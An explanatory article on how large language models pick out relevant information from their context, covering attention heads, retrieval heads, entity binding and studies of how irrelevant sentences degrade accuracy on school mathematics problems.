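# How large language models select what matters in their context, and how that selection fails when the situation changes

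## How a language model chooses what to use from its context

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The text it receives for one answer is its context, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far, any documents a search tool has fetched and the results of earlier actions. A context can now be hundreds of thousands of words long, and often only a sentence or two is relevant to the question. The model separates the useful passages from the rest as part of the computation that produces the answer, rather than in a separate stage. It does this mostly through attention, a mechanism that gives each earlier piece of text a weight.

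An answer is therefore only as reliable as this weighting. The model can give weight to an irrelevant sentence, or to a value that a later message has replaced, and will still reply fluently. Researchers study such failures from outside, by changing the context and recording the answers, and from inside, by measuring and altering the network's components. Studying a model from inside requires access to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of these internal studies cover open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and it is often unknown whether their findings hold for the leading commercial systems of 2026.

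### From tokens to a prediction

A model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token in the context into a vector, a list of numbers, and then updates these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately.

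Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each block takes the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream. This output stays available to later layers unless another component cancels it by adding its negative. Content added at an early layer can therefore affect the prediction many layers later, even if no later component attends to the original passage again.

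After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a learned direction for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each candidate for the next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the correct token's logit falls by 1 and the others stay the same, its odds fall to about 37 per cent of what they were. Its probability also falls if its own logit stays the same and a competitor's rises, so a researcher can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone whether support for the right answer weakened or support for a wrong one grew.

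Since the residual stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows how to split a logit into the direct contribution of every component. This technique, called direct logit attribution, leaves out the effects a component has by changing the input of later components.

### One attention head, step by step

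An attention block has many heads that run in parallel, and a model with 8 billion parameters has about a thousand heads across all its blocks. Suppose the context contains the sentence "The parcel is in locker 47", followed by other text, and ends with "The parcel is in locker". The next token should be 47, and the model can get that number only from the context.

At the final position, a head multiplies the residual stream by a learned matrix to get a query, which roughly encodes what kind of information would be useful there. It multiplies the stream at every position up to that point by a different matrix to get a key for each, which encodes what that position has to offer. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of their length *d*, is that position's score. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. For a head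 working at position *i*, the weight on position *j* is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where *q* is the query, *k* with a subscript is a key and *s* is a score. A third matrix produces a value vector $v_j$ at each position, the content that the head will carry away. The head averages the values according to the weights, passes the result through an output matrix $W_O$ and adds it to the stream at position *i*:

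$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_jW_O$$

If the weight on 47 is high and the head's matrices preserve the identity of what it reads, the logit of 47 goes up.

The token 47 alone contains nothing about parcels, so its key could not match the query unless the stream at that position already held information about the preceding words. Heads in earlier layers add that information. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and worked it out in toy transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. Composition requires more than one layer, and heads in a one-layer model can only make much cruder associations between single tokens.

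The query and key matrices determine where a head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separate, and they show how the separation can cause errors. A single head in a one-layer model can learn to raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases it reads "keep", and what it writes depends only on "keep", so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This design does make copying easy, and by their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model mainly copied the tokens they read. The separation also means that a large attention weight need not have a large effect. A head may attend strongly to a position but write a tiny vector, or one that lowers the logit of the token it read.

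### Competition for attention, in numbers

The weights sum to 1, so when some text gains weight, other text loses it. The weight on the evidence, meaning the part of the context that contains the correct answer, therefore depends on both its own score and the scores of the other text in the context.

Suppose an attention head gives the evidence an illustrative score of 6 and each of 1,000 neutral tokens a score of −2. The evidence adds e⁶, or about 403, to the softmax denominator. Each neutral token adds e⁻², or about 0.135, so together they add about 135. The evidence's share of the attention is then 403 / (403 + 135), or about 0.75. Doubling the neutral text to 2,000 tokens lowers that share to 403 / (403 + 271), or about 0.60.

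The next example adds three rivals to the original thousand tokens. These are statements that give a different value for what the question asks about ("The parcel is in locker 12"). They closely resemble the evidence, so in this example each scores 5.5, just below it. Each rival adds about 245 to the denominator, as much as 1,800 neutral tokens, and the evidence's share drops to 403 / (403 + 135 + 734), or 0.32.

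The result also depends on what the rivals contain. With three rivals, the evidence still holds the largest single share, 0.32 against 0.19 for each rival. A head that copies in proportion to its weights still favours 47 if the rivals name three different lockers, but if all three name locker 12, their shares add up to 0.58 and the head favours 12, the wrong number.

The gap between the evidence's score and the other tokens' scores determines how much added text reduces the evidence's weight. If the neutral tokens had scored −5 instead of −2, the evidence would have kept a weight of 0.98 with a thousand of them in the context. In the original case, raising the evidence's score by 0.7 would have offset the doubling of the text. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) starts from the same formula and predicts that a few near-copies of the evidence should do more harm than a thousand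 dissimilar tokens. The formula does not determine what scores a real model assigns, and it describes only one head, while the answer depends on the combined output of many.

### What the model brings from training

Asked for the capital of Germany with no documents at all, a model can answer Berlin. This is trained knowledge, which the model stores in its parameters, and the feed-forward blocks seem to hold much of it. Such a block consists of thousands of units. Each compares the residual stream with a learned pattern and, to the degree that the pattern matches, adds a stored vector to the stream:

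$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_u g(x\cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\,w^{\text{out}}_u$$

where $w^{\text{in}}_u$ is the pattern of unit *u*, $w^{\text{out}}_u$ its stored vector and *g* a fixed non-linear function. According to the conjecture in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), the patterns correspond to recurring features of the input text and the stored vectors to the tokens that tend to follow them. The structure resembles attention, with keys and values, except that both come from training and stay the same whatever the context. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents retrieval of knowledge as one interpretation of these blocks, and Elhage and colleagues admit to having had much less success in understanding them than attention heads.

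Attention heads copy information from the context, and feed-forward blocks add information learned in training. Both contribute to the same logits, so when they favor different tokens, the outcome depends on the relative size of their contributions.

Many recent models also use a mixture of experts, in which the feed-forward block consists of many sub-networks and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Besides using attention to select which earlier tokens supply information, these models therefore select which weights process each token.

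### Five kinds of context

Text can fail to answer a question in different ways. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) sort context into five classes by how it relates to a question, here how to complete "The capital of Germany is".

| Kind | Relation to the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | contains the correct answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." |
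| Counterfactual | gives a competing answer to the same question | "The capital of Germany is Munich." |
| Related | states the same relation for a different subject | "The capital of France is Paris." |
| Irrelevant | a coherent sentence from an unrelated domain | "Computers are useful." |
| Random | a token or short string with no bearing on the question | "Calculator." |

Golden context provides evidence for the correct answer, while counterfactual context provides a competing answer. Related context is harder to classify. It contains no information about Germany, but it demonstrates the expected form of answer, and in the example from Kukreja and colleagues it raised the logit of "Berlin". However, a context filled with such statements contains many near-matches for the query. The irrelevant sentence about computers lowered the logit of "Berlin", although it names no other capital.

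The scheme assumes that someone knows the right answer. It fits a fixed fact, such as a capital, better than a fact that changes. If the parcel moves from locker 12 to locker 47, the sentence about locker 12 is golden before the move and a rival afterwards, even though its wording is the same.

### Switching parts off, swapping them and reading them out

Ablation switches a component off to find out what depends on it. The crudest version replaces the component's output with zeros. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push the network into states it never enters in normal use, so researchers learn little from the damage about the component's ordinary role. Researchers can instead substitute the component's average output over many texts, or its output on one other text. Later components sometimes compensate for the missing one, an effect called self-repair, which can make an important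 attention head appear unimportant.

Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run of a model with its output from another. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they include a distracting sentence, and copies a single attention head's output from one run into the other. If the output from the distracted run makes the clean run's answer wrong, the head can pass on the distraction's effect. If the output from the clean run restores the right answer in the distracted run, changing that head is enough to undo the harm, at least for that pair of prompts.

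A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from the model's internal vectors. High accuracy means that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A powerful probe may also have learned the task by itself. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on randomised labels and seeing whether it does nearly as well.

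### Whether attention weights explain an answer

Attention weights are easy to extract and display as highlighted words. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether these weights explain a model's answers in text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Their main models were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text in both directions, with one attention layer on top.

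Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with two other measures of importance: how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word, and how much the output changes when the word is deleted. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement between attention and sensitivity ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. They also tested whether changing the attention weights changed the prediction. In one negative film review, the model's attention fell on "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for a bad rating. Jain and Wallace constructed other weights that fell on "was" instead, and the prediction stayed the same. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. However, when a model detected diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, where a few words are decisive, disturbing the attention did change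 its positive predictions.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text after training, which cut them off from the components that compute them, and no actual model had produced the alternative weights. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, a model scored 0.960 with equal weights for all words and 0.964 with learned weights, so it is unsurprising that rearranging the weights made little difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

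Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with attention as different as possible. They found such models, though the attention differed less from the original than the swapped weights had. They also used the various weights to guide a simpler classifier that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitating model's weights, so learned attention does pick out informative words. But they concede that, given the imitating models, researchers should hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction, rather than a plausible one.

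The two papers' conclusions are more compatible than their titles suggest, because attention can be informative across a dataset and still fail to identify what caused a particular answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports later work on both sides of the debate, including the position that whether attention explains a model's output depends heavily on the task.

Neither of the 2019 papers tested a transformer language model, and transformers give further reasons for caution. In the later layers, the stream at one position holds information from many others, so weight on the position of "47" is also weight on information from other words. The weights also don't show the size or direction of what a head writes. Kukreja and colleagues found heads that put little weight on an unrelated sentence, even though the sentence still influenced other parts of the computation.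 Showing that a head or passage caused an answer therefore requires intervening, such as by ablation or patching, and comparing the answers before and after. Liu measured the evidence's share of attention but did not alter it, and so calls the result predictive, not causal.

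## Retrieval heads: how a model finds a fact in a long text

An attention head can copy the parcel's locker number only if its query matches the key at position 47 better than the keys at thousands of other positions. Researchers first explained how heads do this in text that repeats, then looked for the heads that do it when someone asks for a fact from the text.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that completes repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the context, the pair raises the probability of B when A appears again.

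In the parcel example, where the text ends with "The parcel is in locker", A is "locker" and B is "47". A head in an early layer records at "47" that "locker" came just before it. At the final "locker", a head in a later layer, the induction head, forms a query for positions that come right after an earlier "locker", so it reads "47" and raises the logit of "47".

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, knowledge from training doesn't help the model complete the sequence.

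Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed early, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the architecture to shift when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of this ability, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test with synthetic token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads also seem to take longer to learn when contexts are long. In *On the Emergence of Induction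 Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time needed for an induction head to emerge in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length.

Matching literal repetition isn't enough to answer most questions. If the text also mentions locker 12, "locker" comes before both numbers, and a head that matches only the preceding token can't tell them apart. A question such as "Where can I collect my parcel?" may not repeat any of the answer's wording. Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that similar heads in larger models match tokens that are alike but not identical.

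### The hidden-sentence test

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that copy a fact from a long text into an answer. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a researcher hides one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. One needle recommended eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day. The researchers checked that the models could not answer from knowledge learned in training.

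While a model writes its answer, a head copies a needle token, by their definition, if its largest attention weight falls on that token inside the needle at the moment when the model writes the same token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies:

$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

where *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of those that head *h* copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1.

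Wu and colleagues tested models with 6 to 34 billion parameters from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5). They also tested Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each model, between 45 and 73 per cent of the heads never copied a needle token. Only about 3 to 6 per cent scored above 0.1, and fewer than 1 per cent scored above 0.5. In the abstract, Wu and colleagues summarise the 3 to 6 per cent as less than 5 per cent.

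In Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 trained further on long texts, 12 retrieval heads copied at least one needle token in every context that Wu and colleagues tried. Yi-6B-200K had 36 such heads. The activity of the other retrieval heads depended on the content. Some copied the whole needle, while others copied only part of it, such as the phrase about the sandwich or the one about the park.

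Further training mostly leaves the set of retrieval heads unchanged. The retrieval scores of the original Llama-2-7B, which has a context of 4,000 tokens, correlated at 0.84 with those of the 80K version, so long-context training seems to use heads that already exist. The correlation was 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral-7B and Mixtral. Correlations between model families were close to zero, but this is little evidence of whether the heads work differently, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within each model.

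### What happens without retrieval heads

The retrieval score records only where a head reads, so Wu and colleagues also compared the effect of switching off the highest-scoring heads with that of switching off the same number of random heads. Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6 on the needle test with 20 retrieval heads off and 94.7 with 20 random heads off. Scores fell below 50 when more than 50 retrieval heads, about 5 per cent of all heads, were off.

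The models still wrote fluent sentences. At first they gave incomplete answers, for example mentioning the sandwich but not the park. This fits the finding that some heads copy only parts of the needle. With more heads off, the models made up answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. When they did, the remaining retrieval heads attended mostly to the first tokens of the input, which contained nothing useful. Even with every head working, a model sometimes copied an irrelevant passage because its retrieval heads attended to the wrong part of the text.

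Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on questions about recent news articles in its context, school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mainly test knowledge from training. For GSM8K and MMLU, they had the model either write out its reasoning or give only an answer.

| Task | All heads on | 50 / 100 retrieval heads off | 50 / 100 random heads off |
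|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (F1) | 55.7 | 47.5 / 32.3 | 56.7 / 55.4 |
| GSM8K with written steps (% correct) | 45.1 | 22.1 / 2.0 | 34.4 / 21.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only (% correct) | 2.5 | 1.8 / 2.3 | 2.8 / 2.3 |
| MMLU with written steps (% correct) | 43.6 | 26.1 / 24.8 | 37.6 / 29.3 |
| MMLU, answer only (% correct) | 57.0 | 57.2 / 54.0 | 55.6 / 54.2 |

The two groups of heads differed most clearly on the news questions. Switching off 100 retrieval heads lowered the model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, by over 20 points, while switching off 100 random heads barely changed it.

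Written reasoning also depends on retrieval, because each step uses numbers from the question or from earlier steps. In one problem, Mishka buys three pairs each of shorts, trousers and shoes, at $16.50, $22.50 and $42 a pair. With 100 retrieval heads turned off, the model left out the shoes, got the other prices wrong and arrived at $125 instead of $243. But accuracy on GSM8K fell by more than half even with 100 random heads turned off instead, so some of the damage comes from removing about a tenth of the model's heads, whichever they are.

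The last row is the main evidence for the claim that answers from trained knowledge hardly need retrieval heads. The model got almost no GSM8K problems right without written steps, so its score had no room to fall, but on MMLU it kept nearly all of its accuracy when it answered directly. Wu and colleagues also used MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, but the scores with written reasoning were low in every condition, between 9.3 and 14.2.

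### Which value belongs to which name

The needle test contains a single relevant sentence. Real documents often contain many similar ones, such as a list of parcels and their lockers, and a model must match each value to the right name, which is called binding.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts with statements such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand". Asked about Bob, the model should answer Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt found that the model adds a kind of label, a binding ID, to the vectors at a name and at its country. For the country *a* in pair number *k*, the vector is approximately

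$$\Gamma(a,k)=f(a)+b(k)$$

where *f(a)* represents the country and *b(k)* the label. The vector at the name has the same form, with its own version of the label. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose label matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by changing the labels but not the countries. In LLaMA-30b, they estimated the difference between the first and second labels from 500 examples, then added it to the vector at the first country and subtracted it from the vector at the second. If the theory is right, the model should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Accuracy measured against the original text fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second. Swapping the labels on the names had the same effect. Swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 0.97, as expected, because each name again shared a label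 with its own country. Using random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

When Feng and Steinhardt gave the two pairs similar labels, LLaMA-13b chose between the countries at about chance level. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. Their texts had only two or three pairs.

### Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three ways of retrieving a bound value. Consider this text:

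"Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea."

If a text pairs people with the food or drink they love, a model asked what Tim loves might find the answer, "tea", in three ways. It might use position, finding that Tim is in the fourth pair and reading the food or drink there. It might look for the item bound to the name "Tim", which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the lexical mechanism. Or it might use the reflexive mechanism, in which it has already obtained a pointer to "tea" and uses it to find that word in the text.

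All three give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues prepared a second text in which they come apart: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea." This time the question is what Ann loves. They ran the model on it, took the residual stream at the last position just before the model retrieves the answer and patched it into the run on the first text. The new answer depends on which information the model uses:

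| Information from the second text | Match in the first text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position: second pair | Joe's pair | jam |
| Name: Ann | Ann's pair | ale |
| Pointer: pie | the word "pie" | pie |

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the patch had carried over the finished answer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed Ann's food in the second text to cod, a word that does not appear in the first. When they patched at the same layer, the model did not answer "cod", so the vector held a pointer, and the first text contained nothing it could point to. When they patched one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod".

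The model needs the pointer because heads can only read earlier positions. Since "Tim" comes before "tea", the vector at "tea" can contain information about "Tim", but not the other way around. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't look for a name with "tea" attached to it and has to obtain a pointer to "Tim" first.

With 20 groups in the list, position worked well only near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for about 20 per cent of the answers of Gemma-2-2b-it, a model with 2 billion parameters. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right position, which suggests that the model knew roughly where to look but not exactly. The name and the pointer gave more precise information there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expressed the combination as a score for the item in each group *i*:

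$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_{\text{lex}}\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centered on the group that position indicates, $i_P$, and its width σ is greatest in the middle of the list. The other two terms each add weight to one group, either the one indicated by the name ($i_L$) or the one indicated by the pointer ($i_R$). These two weights also vary with the group's place in the list. The formula's predictions scored about 0.95 for similarity to Gemma's output, where 1 means identical. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely.

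Which of the other mechanisms matters more depends on the question. When the model was asked for the first item in a group, removing the pointer from the formula lowered the match from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the name hardly changed it. When the model was asked for the last of three items, the name mattered more, and removing it lowered the match from 0.94 to 0.75.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler sentences with no names or objects between the groups. As they added more filler, the lexical mechanism had less effect. With 10,000 tokens of filler, Gemma had almost no usable positional information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest that this may help explain why models often miss facts in the middle of long inputs. The filler test covered one small model and one task, so the explanation is tentative. The lists also never repeated a name, so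 they did not test conversations that give one name several values in turn, where the name alone does not identify the right value.

### Other ways to find retrieval heads

The binding experiments changed whole vectors and did not establish which heads retrieve the information. Wu and colleagues' score identifies only heads that copy text word for word, and a head that finds a relevant paragraph without copying its words would score poorly. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore measured how much attention each head gives to the relevant documents while the model processes the question. They used 70 realistic questions about long chat histories instead of needle tests.

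In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this measure were also among the top 32 by the original score. Switching off the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Switching off the original 32 did much less damage, which is surprising because Wu and colleagues used needle tests to choose them. The original score evidently misses heads that the model needs even for simple copying, and the figure of under 5 per cent depends on what counts as retrieval. *DySCO* (2026) describes a method for adjusting attention while a model generates text, and it builds on the query-focused heads because they carry over well to other kinds of text and task.

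Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, confirmed that retrieval heads are important in newer models. Bayram identified them with a different measure, how often a head's largest weight falls on the needle as the model starts its answer. By this measure, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had between 42 and 87 retrieval heads, or 4 to 9 per cent of their heads. Switching off all 87 in OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy on the needle test from 1.00 to 0.00, while switching off 87 random heads had no effect. The heads identified by this measure and by a stricter one based on copying overlapped by 47 per cent in OLMo-2 and only 22 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

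Bayram mainly asked how retrieval heads depend on rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which most open models use to represent the order of tokens. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Pair *i* turns by $\theta^{-2i/d}$ radians per token, where *d* is the number of values in each query and θ is a constant that developers raise to extend a model's context. In OLMo-2, with *d* = 128 and θ = 500,000, the fastest pair completes a full turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 2.6 million. The slow pairs hardly rotate between a question and a distant fact, so a query and a key can still match in those pairs.

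Retrieval seems to depend on these slow pairs. When Bayram set the slowest 32 of the 128 numbers to zero in the retrieval heads, recall fell from 1.00 to 0.18. Setting 32 randomly chosen numbers to zero instead lowered it only to 0.98. Retrieval heads still formed in a model with a high θ. Qwen2.5-7B, with a θ of 1,000,000, had 59, while LLaMA-2-7B, with a θ of 10,000, had 42. But these models also differ in their architecture and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of θ.

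*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares models of equal size and finds that those with fewer, wider heads are better at long-context retrieval than those with many narrow ones. The models with wide heads had about as many retrieval heads, although they had fewer heads overall. Training can also strengthen retrieval. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes a method that switches off a model's retrieval heads to produce worse responses, then trains the model on the contrast between these and its normal responses. All four models in the experiments improved on long-context tasks, and the gains were largest in models where a few heads did most of the retrieval.

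### Models above 8 billion parameters

Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in all their larger models, including one with 34 billion parameters, but they report the effect of switching them off for only two of these, Mixtral and Jamba. Jamba combines attention with a state-space model, another mechanism for processing sequences. In both models, switching off retrieval heads reduced performance on the needle test more than switching off random heads. Bayram set the slow RoPE numbers to zero in models of up to 14 billion parameters and again saw recall fall.

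Zhang and colleagues used models as large as Llama-3.1-70B, though they used its heads to select text and did not switch them off. In one task, the model had to check claims about a book. It was right 63.9 per cent of the time when given the whole book, and 74.1 per cent when given only the five chapters to which its query-focused heads attended most. The heads of the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B found the relevant chapters almost as well, with a recall of 94.6 per cent against 98.2 for the 70B model. But the small model scored only 24.4 per cent on the claims when given the five chapters its own heads selected, so finding the evidence was not its main difficulty.

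The evidence from larger models is better for binding. Feng and Steinhardt did most of their experiments on LLaMA-30b, and swapping labels worked more reliably in larger models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and found the same three mechanisms in all of them. These are all open models from 2025 or earlier, and none of the studies tested a leading commercial model of 2026.

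## One irrelevant sentence in a mathematics problem

In the needle test, researchers hide one useful sentence in a long irrelevant text. They have also done the reverse, adding one irrelevant sentence, called a distractor, to a short problem in which everything else matters. School mathematics suits this second test because each problem has one correct answer, and researchers can check that the distractor doesn't change it.

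### Maria's soap

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the first controlled test of this kind in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. In one of their problems, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, each bar lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The answer is $48. With an irrelevant sentence added about Maria's neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months, the model gave a different wrong answer for each of three prompting methods. When it reasoned step by step, it multiplied $8 by 12 and got $96. When it wrote a short program, it got $192. When it first split the problem into smaller questions, it treated the neighbour's 10 months as Maria's and got $960, the only one of the three answers that used the number from the added sentence.

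The benchmark, GSM-IC, starts from 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of the prompting methods had solved. Shi and colleagues generated the extra sentences from templates and varied three properties: whether the sentence fits the problem's topic, whether it mentions someone connected to a person in the problem (such as Maria's neighbour), and whether its number is within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution. They checked by hand that the sentences left the answers unchanged. They tested a sample of 4,000 of the full set's 58,052 problems, or about 40 versions of each original.

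Their models, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, are now history. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from code-davinci-002.

| Prompting method | Original problems | Irrelevant sentence added | Same, with instruction to ignore it | Same, with majority vote of 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, after one worked example | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 88.1 |
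| Split into smaller questions | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 93.4 |
| Write a program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.6 |
| Step by step, no worked example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 64.3 |

Adding one irrelevant sentence lowered the model's accuracy by 15 to 29 points. The model also rarely solved every version of a problem that it saw. It did so for only 6 of the 100 problems with step-by-step prompting and a worked example, and for 18 when it split the problems into smaller questions.

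Any change of wording might have caused some of this loss, because Shi and colleagues had selected problems that the model could already solve. But the loss also depended on the sentence's topic. With step-by-step prompting, accuracy was 80.7 per cent when the sentence was off topic, such as one about somebody's shoe size, and 63.1 per cent when it was on topic. Mentioning a person connected to the problem lowered accuracy from 76.6 to 68.3 per cent. The size of the number in the sentence mattered less. Accuracy was 70.2 per cent when the number was close to those in the problem and 74.6 per cent when it was far from them.

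### Instructions, votes and worked examples

The instruction in the table was "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." With step-by-step prompting, it recovered 5.4 of the 22.6 points lost, about a quarter, and it did not noticeably lower accuracy on ordinary problems. Shi and colleagues also tried it on questions about football reports, which naturally contain irrelevant details, but it added only 1 to 3 points.

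Generating 20 answers to each problem and taking the most common one helped more, although this also improves accuracy on the original problems. For 99.7 per cent of the problems, at least one of the 20 step-by-step answers was correct. The model could therefore solve nearly all the problems despite the irrelevant sentence, but not reliably.

Worked examples are a less dependable remedy. When the example in the prompt contained a distractor that its solution ignored, accuracy on GSM-IC with step-by-step reasoning rose from 72.4 to 76.8 per cent. Using four ordinary examples instead of one raised accuracy on GSM8K from 60.3 to 66.3 per cent, but slightly lowered it on GSM-IC problems with more than two steps. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that examples with irrelevant numbers had mixed effects on Llama 2 models. On complex problems, adding more such examples clearly lowered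 the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model, while the larger models were more stable.

### Oliver's kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) adds irrelevant details that seem to belong to the calculation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The kiwis' size doesn't change the total of 190, but o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

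Mirzadeh and colleagues call this test GSM-NoOp because the added statements require no operation. They used templates based on 100 GSM8K problems and varied the names and numbers. GPT-4o solved 94.9 per cent of the problems without the added statement and 63.1 per cent with it. Phi-3-mini, a small open model, fell from 80.7 to 18.0 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, fell from 92.7 to 77.4 per cent.

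Models often turned a statement into the operation that usually goes with its wording, such as multiplying whenever a problem mentioned a discount. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies at current prices, and the text adds that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10 per cent off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

Worked examples did not fix this either. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved problems that each contained an irrelevant statement, which the solutions left out. Llama-3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. They also tried eight solved versions of the test question itself, with different numbers and no irrelevant statement. Most models still failed, although some that were weaker on ordinary problems improved considerably.

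Mirzadeh and colleagues think these results support their hypothesis that language models match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally. The kiwi answer fits this hypothesis, but it also has a more charitable explanation.

### Is it reasonable to use every number?

Pupils can usually assume that the solution to a school problem needs every number in it. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training problems contained only necessary information. A model that had learned this convention might subtract the small kiwis because the statement would otherwise have no purpose. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems, but they did not test people on GSM-IC.

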